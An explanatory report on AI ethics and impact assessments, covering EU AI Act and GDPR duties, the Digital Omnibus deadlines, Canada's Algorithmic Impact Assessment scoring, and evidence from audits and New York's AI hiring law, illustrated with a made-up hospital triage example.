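# AI ethics assessments: their value, their burden, and how to fit them into existing audit and compliance

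## The assessments an AI system can face, and how one system comes to need several

An AI ethics assessment is a structured review of how an AI system may affect people, such as patients, job applicants or borrowers, and of what its makers or users will do about those effects. Some organisations carry out these reviews voluntarily, often with a checklist from a professional body or a government, while others are legally required to. In the European Union, data protection law has required one form of assessment since 2018, and product safety law has long required another. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and adds several more.

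These duties overlap, so one system can go through half a dozen reviews, done by different people for different readers. The reviews are also of different kinds, and how far one can replace another depends on those differences.

### Forecasts, product checks, audits and certificates

In an impact assessment, an organisation forecasts who a project could harm and how badly, and sets out how it will prevent that harm before the project starts. Each assessment covers a use in a particular place. Two hospitals that install identical software may each need their own, because one has three triage nurses at night and the other has one. The first readers are the managers who decide whether to go ahead, and under some laws a regulator also receives the assessment.

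A conformity assessment checks a product against a fixed set of legal requirements, and the product either passes or fails. A lift or an infusion pump must pass one before its manufacturer may sell it in the EU. The manufacturer does the assessment alone for low-risk products, but for riskier ones it has to bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that the state has authorised for the work. A product that passes carries the CE marking, which buyers throughout the EU rely on. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise products once they are in use, can later demand the documentation behind the marking.

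Audits usually take place after the work is done. Auditors come from the internal audit department or an outside firm, and they did not do the work under review. They compare evidence with criteria on behalf of a board, a customer or a regulator. For example, an impact assessment may include a prediction that nurses will overrule the software when it is wrong. An auditor can sample the logs six months later to check whether they did.

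To certify a management system, auditors examine the organisation. A management system is the set of documented policies, roles and checks through which an organisation handles one subject, such as information security (the usual standard is ISO/IEC 27001) or AI (ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023). It works through controls, which are specific measures that someone can test, such as a monthly accuracy check. An outside certification body audits the system and issues a certificate, normally for three years with a visit each year, which the organisation shows to customers. Customers can infer from the certificate that the organisation handles risk in an orderly way, but it is weak evidence about any one product.

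In practice the four assessments overlap. A notified body that assesses a product often also audits the manufacturer's quality management system, and the manufacturer's file will contain an analysis of possible harms that closely resembles an impact assessment.

### From a voluntary checklist to legal duties

The EU's first attempt at a general AI assessment was voluntary. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose ethics guidelines of 2019 named seven requirements:

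- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

In July 2020, after a trial with several hundred participants, the group published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which turns each requirement into questions for a project team. The questions include whether the team has a procedure against unfair bias in the data and the design, whether someone can stop the system safely, and what keeps users from relying on it too much. The group also advised teams to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before starting the list.

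The list was voluntary and useful to people who already meant well. A team answered questions about its own work, could skip the awkward ones, and sent the answers to no one.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and a good part of the checklist became law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the whole Act as it now stands. Article 14 requires makers of certain systems to design them so that the people in charge can halt them, with a "stop" button or something similar, and stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Other articles cover data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and security. The advice about fundamental rights also became a duty, which the European Parliament had pressed for during the negotiations. Environmental effects remained mostly a matter for voluntary codes.

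The Act's strict duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III (recruitment, credit scoring, emergency triage and so on), or because it is, or is part of, a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an outside conformity assessment. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Three assessments matter most.

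Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management system from development until the AI system goes out of use. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them, tests the AI system against metrics fixed in advance, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or the information it supplies, so it does not cover a shortage of night nurses at the customer's site.

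Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is older than the AI Act, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people, including the large-scale use of health records. Whoever decides why and how to process the data must carry out the assessment. It describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the remedies.

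Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use an Annex III system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that score credit or price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups will be affected and what could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

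### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Most of this is not yet binding. Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

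The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reason: technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard whose reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, each provider has to work out alone what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for its product, without knowing whether an authority will agree.

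The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) how the dates were set. The Commission wanted a flexible start, six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates. Organisations can now plan around fixed dates, but the dates will not move if the standards are delayed again.

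The Omnibus also contains measures to reduce duplicate work. Deployers may cross-refer from a FRIA to a DPIA, and the Commission may lift AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Neither measure entirely removes any of the assessments that a hospital and its supplier face today.

### A hospital buys triage software

In an invented example, a regional government runs a public hospital where nurses sort arriving emergency patients by urgency. The hospital wants to buy software that a company developed and sells under its own name. The software processes each patient's complaint, age, vital signs and earlier records, produces an urgency level from one to five, and suggests which tests to order first. A nurse sees the result and can change it. The company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

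The supplier first determines the software's legal class, under the supervision of the market surveillance authority. The class depends on the supplier's stated purpose for the software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count sales material and instructions for use as part of that statement, so a supplier whose brochure promotes a high-risk use cannot avoid the high-risk class with a disclaimer in the terms of service. The guidelines are not binding.

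Point 5(d) of Annex III explicitly covers emergency patient triage. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people. Software that scores a person's state of health from personal records does profile them, so it cannot be exempted. The system remains high-risk even though a nurse makes the final decision. As Osborne Clarke explains in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and having that oversight does not change their classification.

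The second route applies because the system suggests tests. Software that gives clinical guidance for an individual patient is likely to be a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, one of the Annex I laws. In Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026), the lawyer Nils Lölfing says AI devices are high-risk from roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, upward, because those classes need a notified body. Software that informs treatment decisions is in Class IIa or higher.

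If the hospital had bought a tool that only sorted the queue, the software would be high-risk through Annex III alone, and under Article 43(2) the supplier would check its own conformity with no outside body involved. Because the software also makes clinical suggestions, it follows the device procedure and a notified body examines it.

Lawyers could still argue about whether both routes apply at once. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines to mean that they do. Eglovitch quotes a less clear sentence from the same draft: triage systems that meet the product test "will be classified as high-risk pursuant to that provision", which could be read to mean only that provision. The answer matters to the hospital because Article 27 applies only to Annex III systems, so if only the product route applied, the hospital would owe no FRIA. The Act itself supports applying both, because Article 6(2)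 applies "in addition to" the product route and, since the Omnibus, Article 43(3) has contained a rule for systems that belong to both classes.

The table sets out what follows for the two organisations, with the AI Act triggers from the amended text in Osborne Clarke.

| Assessment | Trigger | Who carries it out | Who receives the result | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (AI Act, Art. 9) | The software is high-risk | Supplier | Notified body, as part of the technical file; market surveillance authority on request | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
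| Quality management system (AI Act, Art. 17, and device law) | The supplier sells a high-risk system that is also a medical device | Supplier sets it up; notified body audits it | Supplier, as part of the certification | Device law: now. AI Act: as in the first row |
| Conformity assessment (device law, plus AI Act requirements under Art. 43(3)) | The software is a device of Class IIa or above | Supplier applies; notified body examines | Supplier gets the certificate; buyers see the CE marking | Device law: now. AI Act: as in the first row |
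| DPIA for development (GDPR, Art. 35) | The supplier trains the software on identifiable patient records on a large scale | Supplier | Supplier's management; data protection authority if a high risk remains | Now |
| DPIA for use (GDPR, Art. 35) | The hospital processes health data on a large scale | Hospital, with advice from its data protection officer | Hospital management; data protection authority if a high risk remains | Now |
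| FRIA (AI Act, Art. 27) | A public body is about to use an Annex III system for the first time | Hospital | Market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Security certification (ISO/IEC 27001) | The hospital's tender demands it | Certification body audits the supplier | Supplier, who shows it to customers | When the contract demands it |
| Voluntary ethics review, for example with the Assessment List | Hospital policy | Project team or ethics committee | Hospital management | Any time |

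The dates in the last column are not fully settled, because Article 113, which sets them, has no rule for a system in both classes. Lölfing describes the Omnibus as giving medical devices until August 2028, but the FRIA attaches to the Annex III class, so its deadline is more naturally December 2027. A careful hospital would work to the December 2027 date.

Under Article 111(2), a system that reached the market before the duties apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, one lawful sale before then exempts later units of the same type and model, so a hospital could buy an unchanged older model in 2029 and still fall under the exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

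The purchase also brings registration duties, which involve no assessment. The supplier must register the software in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of it and may not use an unregistered system. The AI Act does not define "public authority". A hospital that a regional government runs directly probably is one. A hospital with its own legal status would have to check whether it is one, but it would have to carry out the FRIA either way because it is a body governed by public law.

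Suppose the software underrates the urgency of older patients, whose heart attacks often come without chest pain. The supplier should record that hazard in its risk management file, and the notified body should look for it in the clinical evidence. The hospital should identify it in both the DPIA, as a risk from processing these patients' data, and the FRIA, as a harm to a particular group. The Act already links some of this work. Article 13 obliges the supplier to report, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups, and the hospital must use the supplier's information in both of its assessments. But all four documents could record the hazard while the software continues to give these patients too low a priority. Do the assessments change the software or the hospital's decision to use it? And if four sets of people need the same finding, can one of them do the work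 for all?

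## How an assessment can change a system or stop it

An assessment changes the software, or how people use it, only when someone with authority learns something from it in time and acts on it. In the hospital example, the supplier's product manager could retrain the software on more cases of heart attack without chest pain. The head of the emergency department could have a nurse recheck every older patient whom the software rates as non-urgent. The hospital's board could refuse to buy it.

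Each of these outcomes depends on a chain of steps, and a break in one place wastes the work done everywhere else.

### What has to go right

An assessment has to start while changes are still easy to make. If the hospital starts before it writes the tender, it can make accuracy figures for patients over 75 a condition of bidding. Once it has signed the contract, it has to ask for the figures as a favour or pay for them. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on many kinds of official assessment, cites several studies in which assessments came after the key policy decisions. Some health assessments never reached decision-makers because they weren't finished in time. A good trigger is therefore a step the project cannot skip, such as a budget request or the publication of a tender.

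Different people usually hold the facts an assessment needs. Suppose the supplier knows that its software is less accurate for patients over 75, and the night nurses know that most of their patients after midnight are over 75. The supplier may consider its finding minor, and the nurses may never hear of it. Together, the two facts mean that the software is least accurate after midnight, when only one nurse is on duty. Assessors need access to both facts, and they usually need a contractual right to see the supplier's figures. They also need to know enough to follow up on vague answers.

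They should also hear from people who expect the project to go wrong, such as triage nurses, a geriatrician or a patients' group. A project team that has spent months collecting reasons to go ahead is a poor judge of the reasons to stop. Critics need to see the plans before the team settles them, and they need a written answer to each objection so that the person who decides can see what the team rejected and why.

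That person must be able to say no, which is difficult for anyone who reports to the project's sponsor. It helps to decide in advance what result would be bad enough to stop the system. Wirth, Maftei and colleagues, in *Towards Trusted AI*, a proposal from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argue that an assessment needs measurable indicators as well as principles and questions, because thresholds help people choose between remedies. For example, the hospital could decide that it will not go live if the software underrates urgent patients over 75 more often than its own nurses do. If it chooses the limit only after seeing the figures, managers who have already announced a launch date will find almost any result tolerable.

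When approval comes with conditions, each condition needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it. "The head nurse will train all triage staff by 1 March, and untrained staff will work without the software" is better than "Staff will receive training" because it makes someone responsible and anyone can check on 2 March whether the training happened.

Outsiders then need a record they can use. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), from the American research institute Data & Society, divides an assessment process into ten components, ending with harms and redress, and describes how each can fail. A record is most useful for redress. If the software sends a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room, the family will want to know what the hospital knew about the risk and what it had promised to do.

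### A questionnaire with consequences

Canada's federal government has built most of these steps into one procedure. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that federal departments developed or bought after April 2020 and use to make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a visa or a benefit. Before a system goes into use, the department must complete an online questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for departments, maintains the questionnaire. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the version in use in May 2026, which awards points for answers to 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the risk.

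| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: project (reasons for automating, clients served) | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: system | 9 | 17 |
| Risk: algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Risk: data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Mitigation: consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation: data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
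| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). Mitigation affects the level only if a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), in which case it deducts 15% from its risk score.

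The hospital is not a Canadian department, but anyone may reuse the questionnaire under an open licence. Suppose the triage software earned 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which would put it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 80.75, or 48%, and the software would drop to Level II, but with 61 it would stay at Level III.

The level then determines the department's duties. Higher levels bring stricter review by outside experts and more human involvement in the decisions. Under the 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system also needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. This automatic link is the main strength of a scored design, because a project team that wanted to avoid human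 review would have to change its answers, which the public can read, rather than argue its case in a meeting.

The timing is sensible too. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage. It completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system as built. It publishes the second version on the government's open data portal. After that, it must review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that significant changes to a system may also require updating its privacy and security assessments.

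The scoring has weak points. A team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer the less its team knows about it. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a team that consulted nobody could still earn the deduction with 62 of the other 67. No score is high enough to bar a system. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against people based only on a predicted probability of crime.

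### Canada's published record

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found only one completed assessment in February 2021, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 there were 22, according to Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The immigration department had a large share of them, and listed seven in a 2023 answer to a parliamentary question (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *CIMM*, 2023). One of the department's assessments, published in January 2022, covers software that sorts visa applications from abroad, a task similar to the hospital's. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has added others since, including one in August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport programme.

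Twenty-two is a small number for a national government after more than four years. Either few systems fell within the directive or some departments did not comply, and the Secretariat seems to have been unsure which. One stated goal of its fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a summary every year. It also proposed that departments log complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the system, and use the log to correct faults. This would have shifted attention from what a team predicts to what happens afterwards. A less welcome proposal would have dropped the duty to release source code, on the grounds that departments no longer have to release the code of any other government software.

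The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, and added more detailed questions and more space for explanations to the questionnaire. In May 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed 85 questions, and there are now 106. The portal is poorly suited to showing whether the extra 21 questions lead departments to build better systems.

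This is because departments only have to publish the final version of the questionnaire. If a team abandons a project after the first questionnaire gives a Level IV result, it has no final version to release, so the portal leaves out projects that an assessment stopped at the design stage. The portal also isn't enough to establish what changed in the other projects. The best evidence would be a comparison of a system's answers at the design stage with its answers before launch, but departments don't have to publish the design-stage answers.

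### What outsiders find

Canada's departments answer questions about their own projects, but an organisation can also bring in an outsider. In November 2020 the drug company AstraZeneca published principles for its use of AI, for instance that systems should be fair and explainable. In late 2021 it had a professional services firm check how far its business units had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for the audit and went through it, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. Their study predates the AI Act, but few others describe such an audit from the inside.

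The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI overall and looked closely at selected projects. They relied on interviews and documents and did not test any AI models. Even so, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, more than one employee works in a year. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 coordinating the company's work on AI governance.

Most of the difficulties had little to do with technology. People disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. The company gave up on a precise definition and listed examples instead. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test. Research staff took risk to mean harm to patients, while sales staff took it to mean financial or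 contractual trouble. The auditors had no complete inventory of AI systems, so they relied on the business units to suggest projects for close review. Managers who choose what an auditor sees may leave out the worst cases, even unintentionally.

Purchased systems were harder still. When the auditors asked what data a supplier had used to train one system, the employee in charge did not know and had already tried and failed to get access to the data. The hospital has the same problem with all of its triage software, whereas AstraZeneca could at least examine the systems it had built itself.

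The approaching audit changed the organisation. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business units set up procedures so that they would have something to show. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting people from its purpose. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that they did not measure whether any AI system behaved differently afterwards. They also disclose that AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship. The funding is a reason for caution about the reported benefits, but less so about the difficulties, which the company had no interest in publicising.

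*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for outside assessors to evaluate individual systems. The assessors interview everyone from managers to users, collect data, code and test results, and then grade each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring, on a four-level scale. The researchers tried the procedure on a document-labelling tool at a large private firm and on a system meant to improve how a public agency allocated housing assistance.

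In an interview, a leader on the document tool project said the tool came from the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, and that there was little evidence it would work. Its developers had not properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for." Users disliked it in testing, and it never went into regular use. At the housing agency, a staff member who worked with the tool wanted to know how its use affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

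Kim and colleagues conclude that an assessment at the idea stage would have made the document tool's failure cheaper. That is plausible, but they judged with hindsight, after the firm had withdrawn the tool. They did not collect the data and test results that their own procedure calls for, or check whether the housing agency acted on the findings. They also did not interview the people with the most at stake, those who needed housing. The trial is therefore decent evidence that outsiders can find serious problems by asking the right people, but it does not yet show that organisations fix them. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC, which sells this kind of assurance.

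### Checklists and discussions

Assessors' findings also depend on the kind of questions they ask. One research team tested this by acting as outside auditor for a Canadian start-up of about 25 people, whose software suggests medication to doctors who treat patients with depression. The software was still in clinical trials. The team applied four published frameworks to it, in versions from 2018 to 2021, so this too is earlier work.

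| Framework | Form | Time to apply | Length of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight into AI Ethics Toolkit (Open Roboethics Institute, a non-profit) | Open questions, with profiles of the people affected | 20 hours | 21 pages |
| Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (EU expert group, 2019) | Mostly yes-or-no questions | 9 hours | 15 pages |
| Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit (San Francisco) | Open questions that lead to risk ratings | 4 hours | 12 pages |
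| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Mostly yes-or-no questions, with a score | 1.5 hours | 9 pages |

One researcher with a limited technical background applied all four, with guidance from a colleague who knew AI and its ethics. The team had already interviewed six people connected with the company and six healthy adults from the public as potential patients, so the full work took more hours than the table shows. The researchers had no clinical training and, after consulting their ethics board, chose not to interview people with depression.

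The researchers thought the open frameworks were better at discovering problems. Using these frameworks led them to talk to people outside the development team and to examine where the interests of different groups conflicted. The checklists steered them towards technical staff and overly simple answers. One question on the EU list, for example, was whether the company had ensured that the system's social impacts were "well understood", and a plain yes would have been enough.

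But the company's two representatives, its chief science officer and its director of research, doubted that two assessors would give the same answers to open questions. They considered vague findings useless, because they had either thought of the point already or could not act on it. They preferred the checklists, which seemed to them less subjective and easier to repeat. They also welcomed the San Francisco toolkit's risk ratings, which resembled their existing quality management work for medical device rules. They had already discussed much of what the four reports contained among themselves.

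Both sides have a point, because an open discussion is good for finding a problem that nobody has named, while a repeatable checklist is good for noticing when a known problem gets worse. The company's representatives suggested holding discussions early in the design and using short checklists at intervals afterwards, and the researchers agreed. For the hospital, this would mean a long meeting with nurses and a geriatrician before the tender, then a monthly check of the few things that worried them most.

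The exercise also revealed a conflict that a general framework cannot settle. The EU list recommended explaining the system's choices in a way all users could understand. The company thought it dangerous to show patients a full list of treatments without a doctor to interpret it, since a patient might obtain one illegally. Regulators also objected to explaining the algorithm to participants during the trial, because that could interfere with the double-blind design, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving which treatment. The company followed the legal requirement rather than the ethical recommendation.

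The study ended with a one-hour discussion with those two people. It recorded their opinions of the reports. The researchers did not examine the software, its data or its algorithm, and they did not check whether anyone later changed the product.

The Dutch government chose the discussion method for its own algorithms. Its Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA in Dutch, FRAIA in English) dates from 2021. A team from different professions discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and method it will use, and how staff will act on the output. The team then identifies the fundamental rights at stake and considers whether any interference with them is justified. Dutch public bodies tested the assessment in a series of pilots.

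The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommends extending the assessment beyond the pilots and creating a "FRAIA community" where organisations, particularly municipalities that use the same algorithm, could share what they learn. It also recommends clarifying how the FRAIA relates to conformity assessments and other risk assessments, and exploring whether to align it with the fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. These recommendations suggest that users valued the discussions and were unsure how they fitted with their other work, but they are not evidence that a municipality changed or dropped an algorithm.

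### The missing comparison

None of these studies documents a system that an assessment stopped, or measures how a system behaved before and after one. Nobody appears to have compared systems that went through an assessment with similar systems that did not. Kim and colleagues describe a real test but leave it to future work. It would be a randomised study over several years, in which assessors diagnose problems, the organisation carries out the remedies, and researchers check whether the system improves more than it would have under other approaches. They also cite earlier research which found that about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

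The most favourable conclusion in this literature comes from *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the AstraZeneca study. Mökander concludes that well-designed audits help organisations identify and mitigate some ethical risks, within significant limits, but warns that, without established good practice, claiming that a system has been audited can do harm by giving people a false sense of security.

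Assessed and unassessed systems are hard to compare. Where the law requires assessments for risky systems, the unassessed systems are mostly the less risky ones, so a count of failures could make assessments look harmful. Careful organisations tend to volunteer for assessment, which biases the result the other way. Researchers would also need to agree on an outcome, such as the share of urgent patients whom the software underrates, and measure it for long enough to see a difference.

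The AI Act's exemption for older systems may accidentally allow a rough test of the effect of assessments. For some years, hospitals will be using similar software from before and after the cut-off, so researchers could compare how the two groups of software treat older patients. The newer software will probably be better for reasons unrelated to any assessment, which would make the comparison less reliable. Researchers would also have to start collecting figures before December 2027 to have a baseline.

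The hospital can run a much smaller check on its own work by writing down its current plan for the software before each assessment. Afterwards, it can list every requested change, who asked for it and whether it was made. If the list is still empty after three assessments, either the plan was excellent from the start or the people in charge ignored the assessments.

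## Why many assessments end as paperwork

An organisation can complete an assessment, file it and carry on as planned. Outsiders rarely see this because most assessments stay internal, so the best evidence comes from the people who write and review them. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 of these people in 17 countries, held between February and April 2025. They included data protection officers, lawyers, consultants and engineers with 4 to 29 years of experience, and 19 came from European countries.

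The interviews were mostly about DPIAs and privacy impact assessments, an older and often voluntary form that is common outside the EU. The researchers found the 26 participants through their own professional contacts, who then suggested others, and do not claim that the group represents the profession. They relied on participants' accounts and did not observe the work. The table shows how many participants raised each of the main benefits and problems.

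| | Topic | Participants (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Compliance and better governance | 11 |
| Benefit | Finding and reducing risks | 9 |
| Benefit | Managers learn what the organisation does with data | 8 |
| Benefit | Protection of the people whose data it is | 7 |
| Benefit | Staff know more about data protection | 6 |
| Problem | Organisation and culture, such as tight budgets or resistance to starting | 23 |
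| Problem | Coordinating the people involved | 14 |
| Problem | Assessing risks and carrying out the remedies | 13 |
| Problem | Staff and managers see the assessment as a burden | 9 |
| Problem | Weak enforcement by data protection authorities | 7 |

Some of the benefits are substantial. In a large organisation, managers may learn from an assessment that a department is doing something risky with personal data. Two participants, in Britain and Poland, said they would stop a project or block an activity if the risks were too high, although the study gives no example of either.

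Seven years after the GDPR made DPIAs compulsory, the participants had no common way of doing them. Fourteen used methods they had developed themselves. They most often mentioned a tool from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, followed by Excel. Half of the 24 who described their approach used a lightweight one or had seen others use one, and some called these approaches box-ticking. A home-made method may suit an organisation better than a general one, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a short assessment is efficient or careless. Insiders can also find this hard to judge, since 12 of the 26 participants had no explicit criterion for deciding whether a finished DPIA was good enough.

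### Starting after the decision

Five participants said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought. The GDPR's deadline does not prevent this, because the assessment is not due until the processing of personal data starts. The hospital could sign the contract for its triage software, assess the software months later in the week before launch, and still meet the deadline.

Even an early assessment has little effect if the organisation has no power over the product. A Belgian researcher in the study pointed out that deployers must carry out the FRIA, while more powerful providers control the system that causes the risk. A Dutch privacy adviser described getting round this by carrying out "umbrella" DPIAs of cloud services, which are not tied to any one customer, and using them to negotiate with the provider. Institutions with enough bargaining power had obtained the right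 to send in independent auditors, who could check, for example, whether the provider deleted data on time. Twenty hospitals that wanted the same triage software could try this together.

Some projects go ahead before the remedies are ready. A data governance manager in Brazil said that their organisation sometimes accepts the remaining risk temporarily and documents the work still to do. This can be reasonable when the risk is small and the period is short, but the acceptance can become permanent if no end date is set.

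### Judging one's own project

The law usually makes the organisation that wants the project responsible for the assessment, and the organisation often assigns the work to one employee. A privacy engineer in the United States who had worked on more than 300 assessments rarely saw a team share the work. The engineer said it was very hard to know whether the answers were accurate without testing them, and that many privacy teams have nobody with auditing skills. A good template can ensure that every question is answered, but people need experience to notice wrong answers.

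Scores can hide the problem. Several participants rated the likelihood and severity of each risk from 1 to 5, and some multiplied the two. If the hospital's project manager rates a missed heart attack 5 for severity and 3 for likelihood, the score is 15. Lowering the likelihood to 2 reduces the score to 10, which may move the software from "high" to "medium" on the organisation's scale even though the software hasn't changed. It would be hard to show that the lower rating was dishonest.

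Organisations also tend to overrate themselves. *APPRAISE* (Dey and Bhaumik, 2024) surveyed 34 organisations in the Netherlands about their compliance with the AI Act. The average actual compliance score was low, and most participants exaggerated how well they complied. The sample is small, and the low score is no surprise because most of the Act's duties did not yet apply. The exaggeration is more worrying, because a self-assessment is only useful if the organisation can recognise its own gaps.

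Self-reporting has the same weakness when governments oversee themselves. City & State (2026) reported in August on a state audit of how New York City governs its own use of AI. The city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. Its technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that is poor evidence that the agencies reported all of them.

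### Deciding that the duty does not apply

Avoiding an assessment is easier than manipulating one. Half of the participants in the interview study used a threshold assessment, a short set of questions to decide whether a project needs a full DPIA. A privacy consultant in the United States warned against broad yes-or-no questions. A manager asked whether a project uses personal data can say no, perhaps sincerely, and skip the full DPIA. If the form asks about names, photographs and fingerprints one by one, they are harder to overlook.

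New York City's law on AI in hiring is a large-scale test of what happens when organisations classify themselves. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

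The first compliance study, *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Because of a flaw in the law, an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer failed to comply, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

That decision is easy to make. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight is outside the law, and only the employer knows what the recruiters do. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that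 lawmakers narrowed the original proposal, which would have covered most such tools. The AI Act is stricter on this point, since the triage software stays high-risk even though a nurse makes the final decision.

The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using theirs or decided that the law did not cover them.

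Later research found much the same. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They calculated that about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, had published an audit. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it does not define its key terms clearly.

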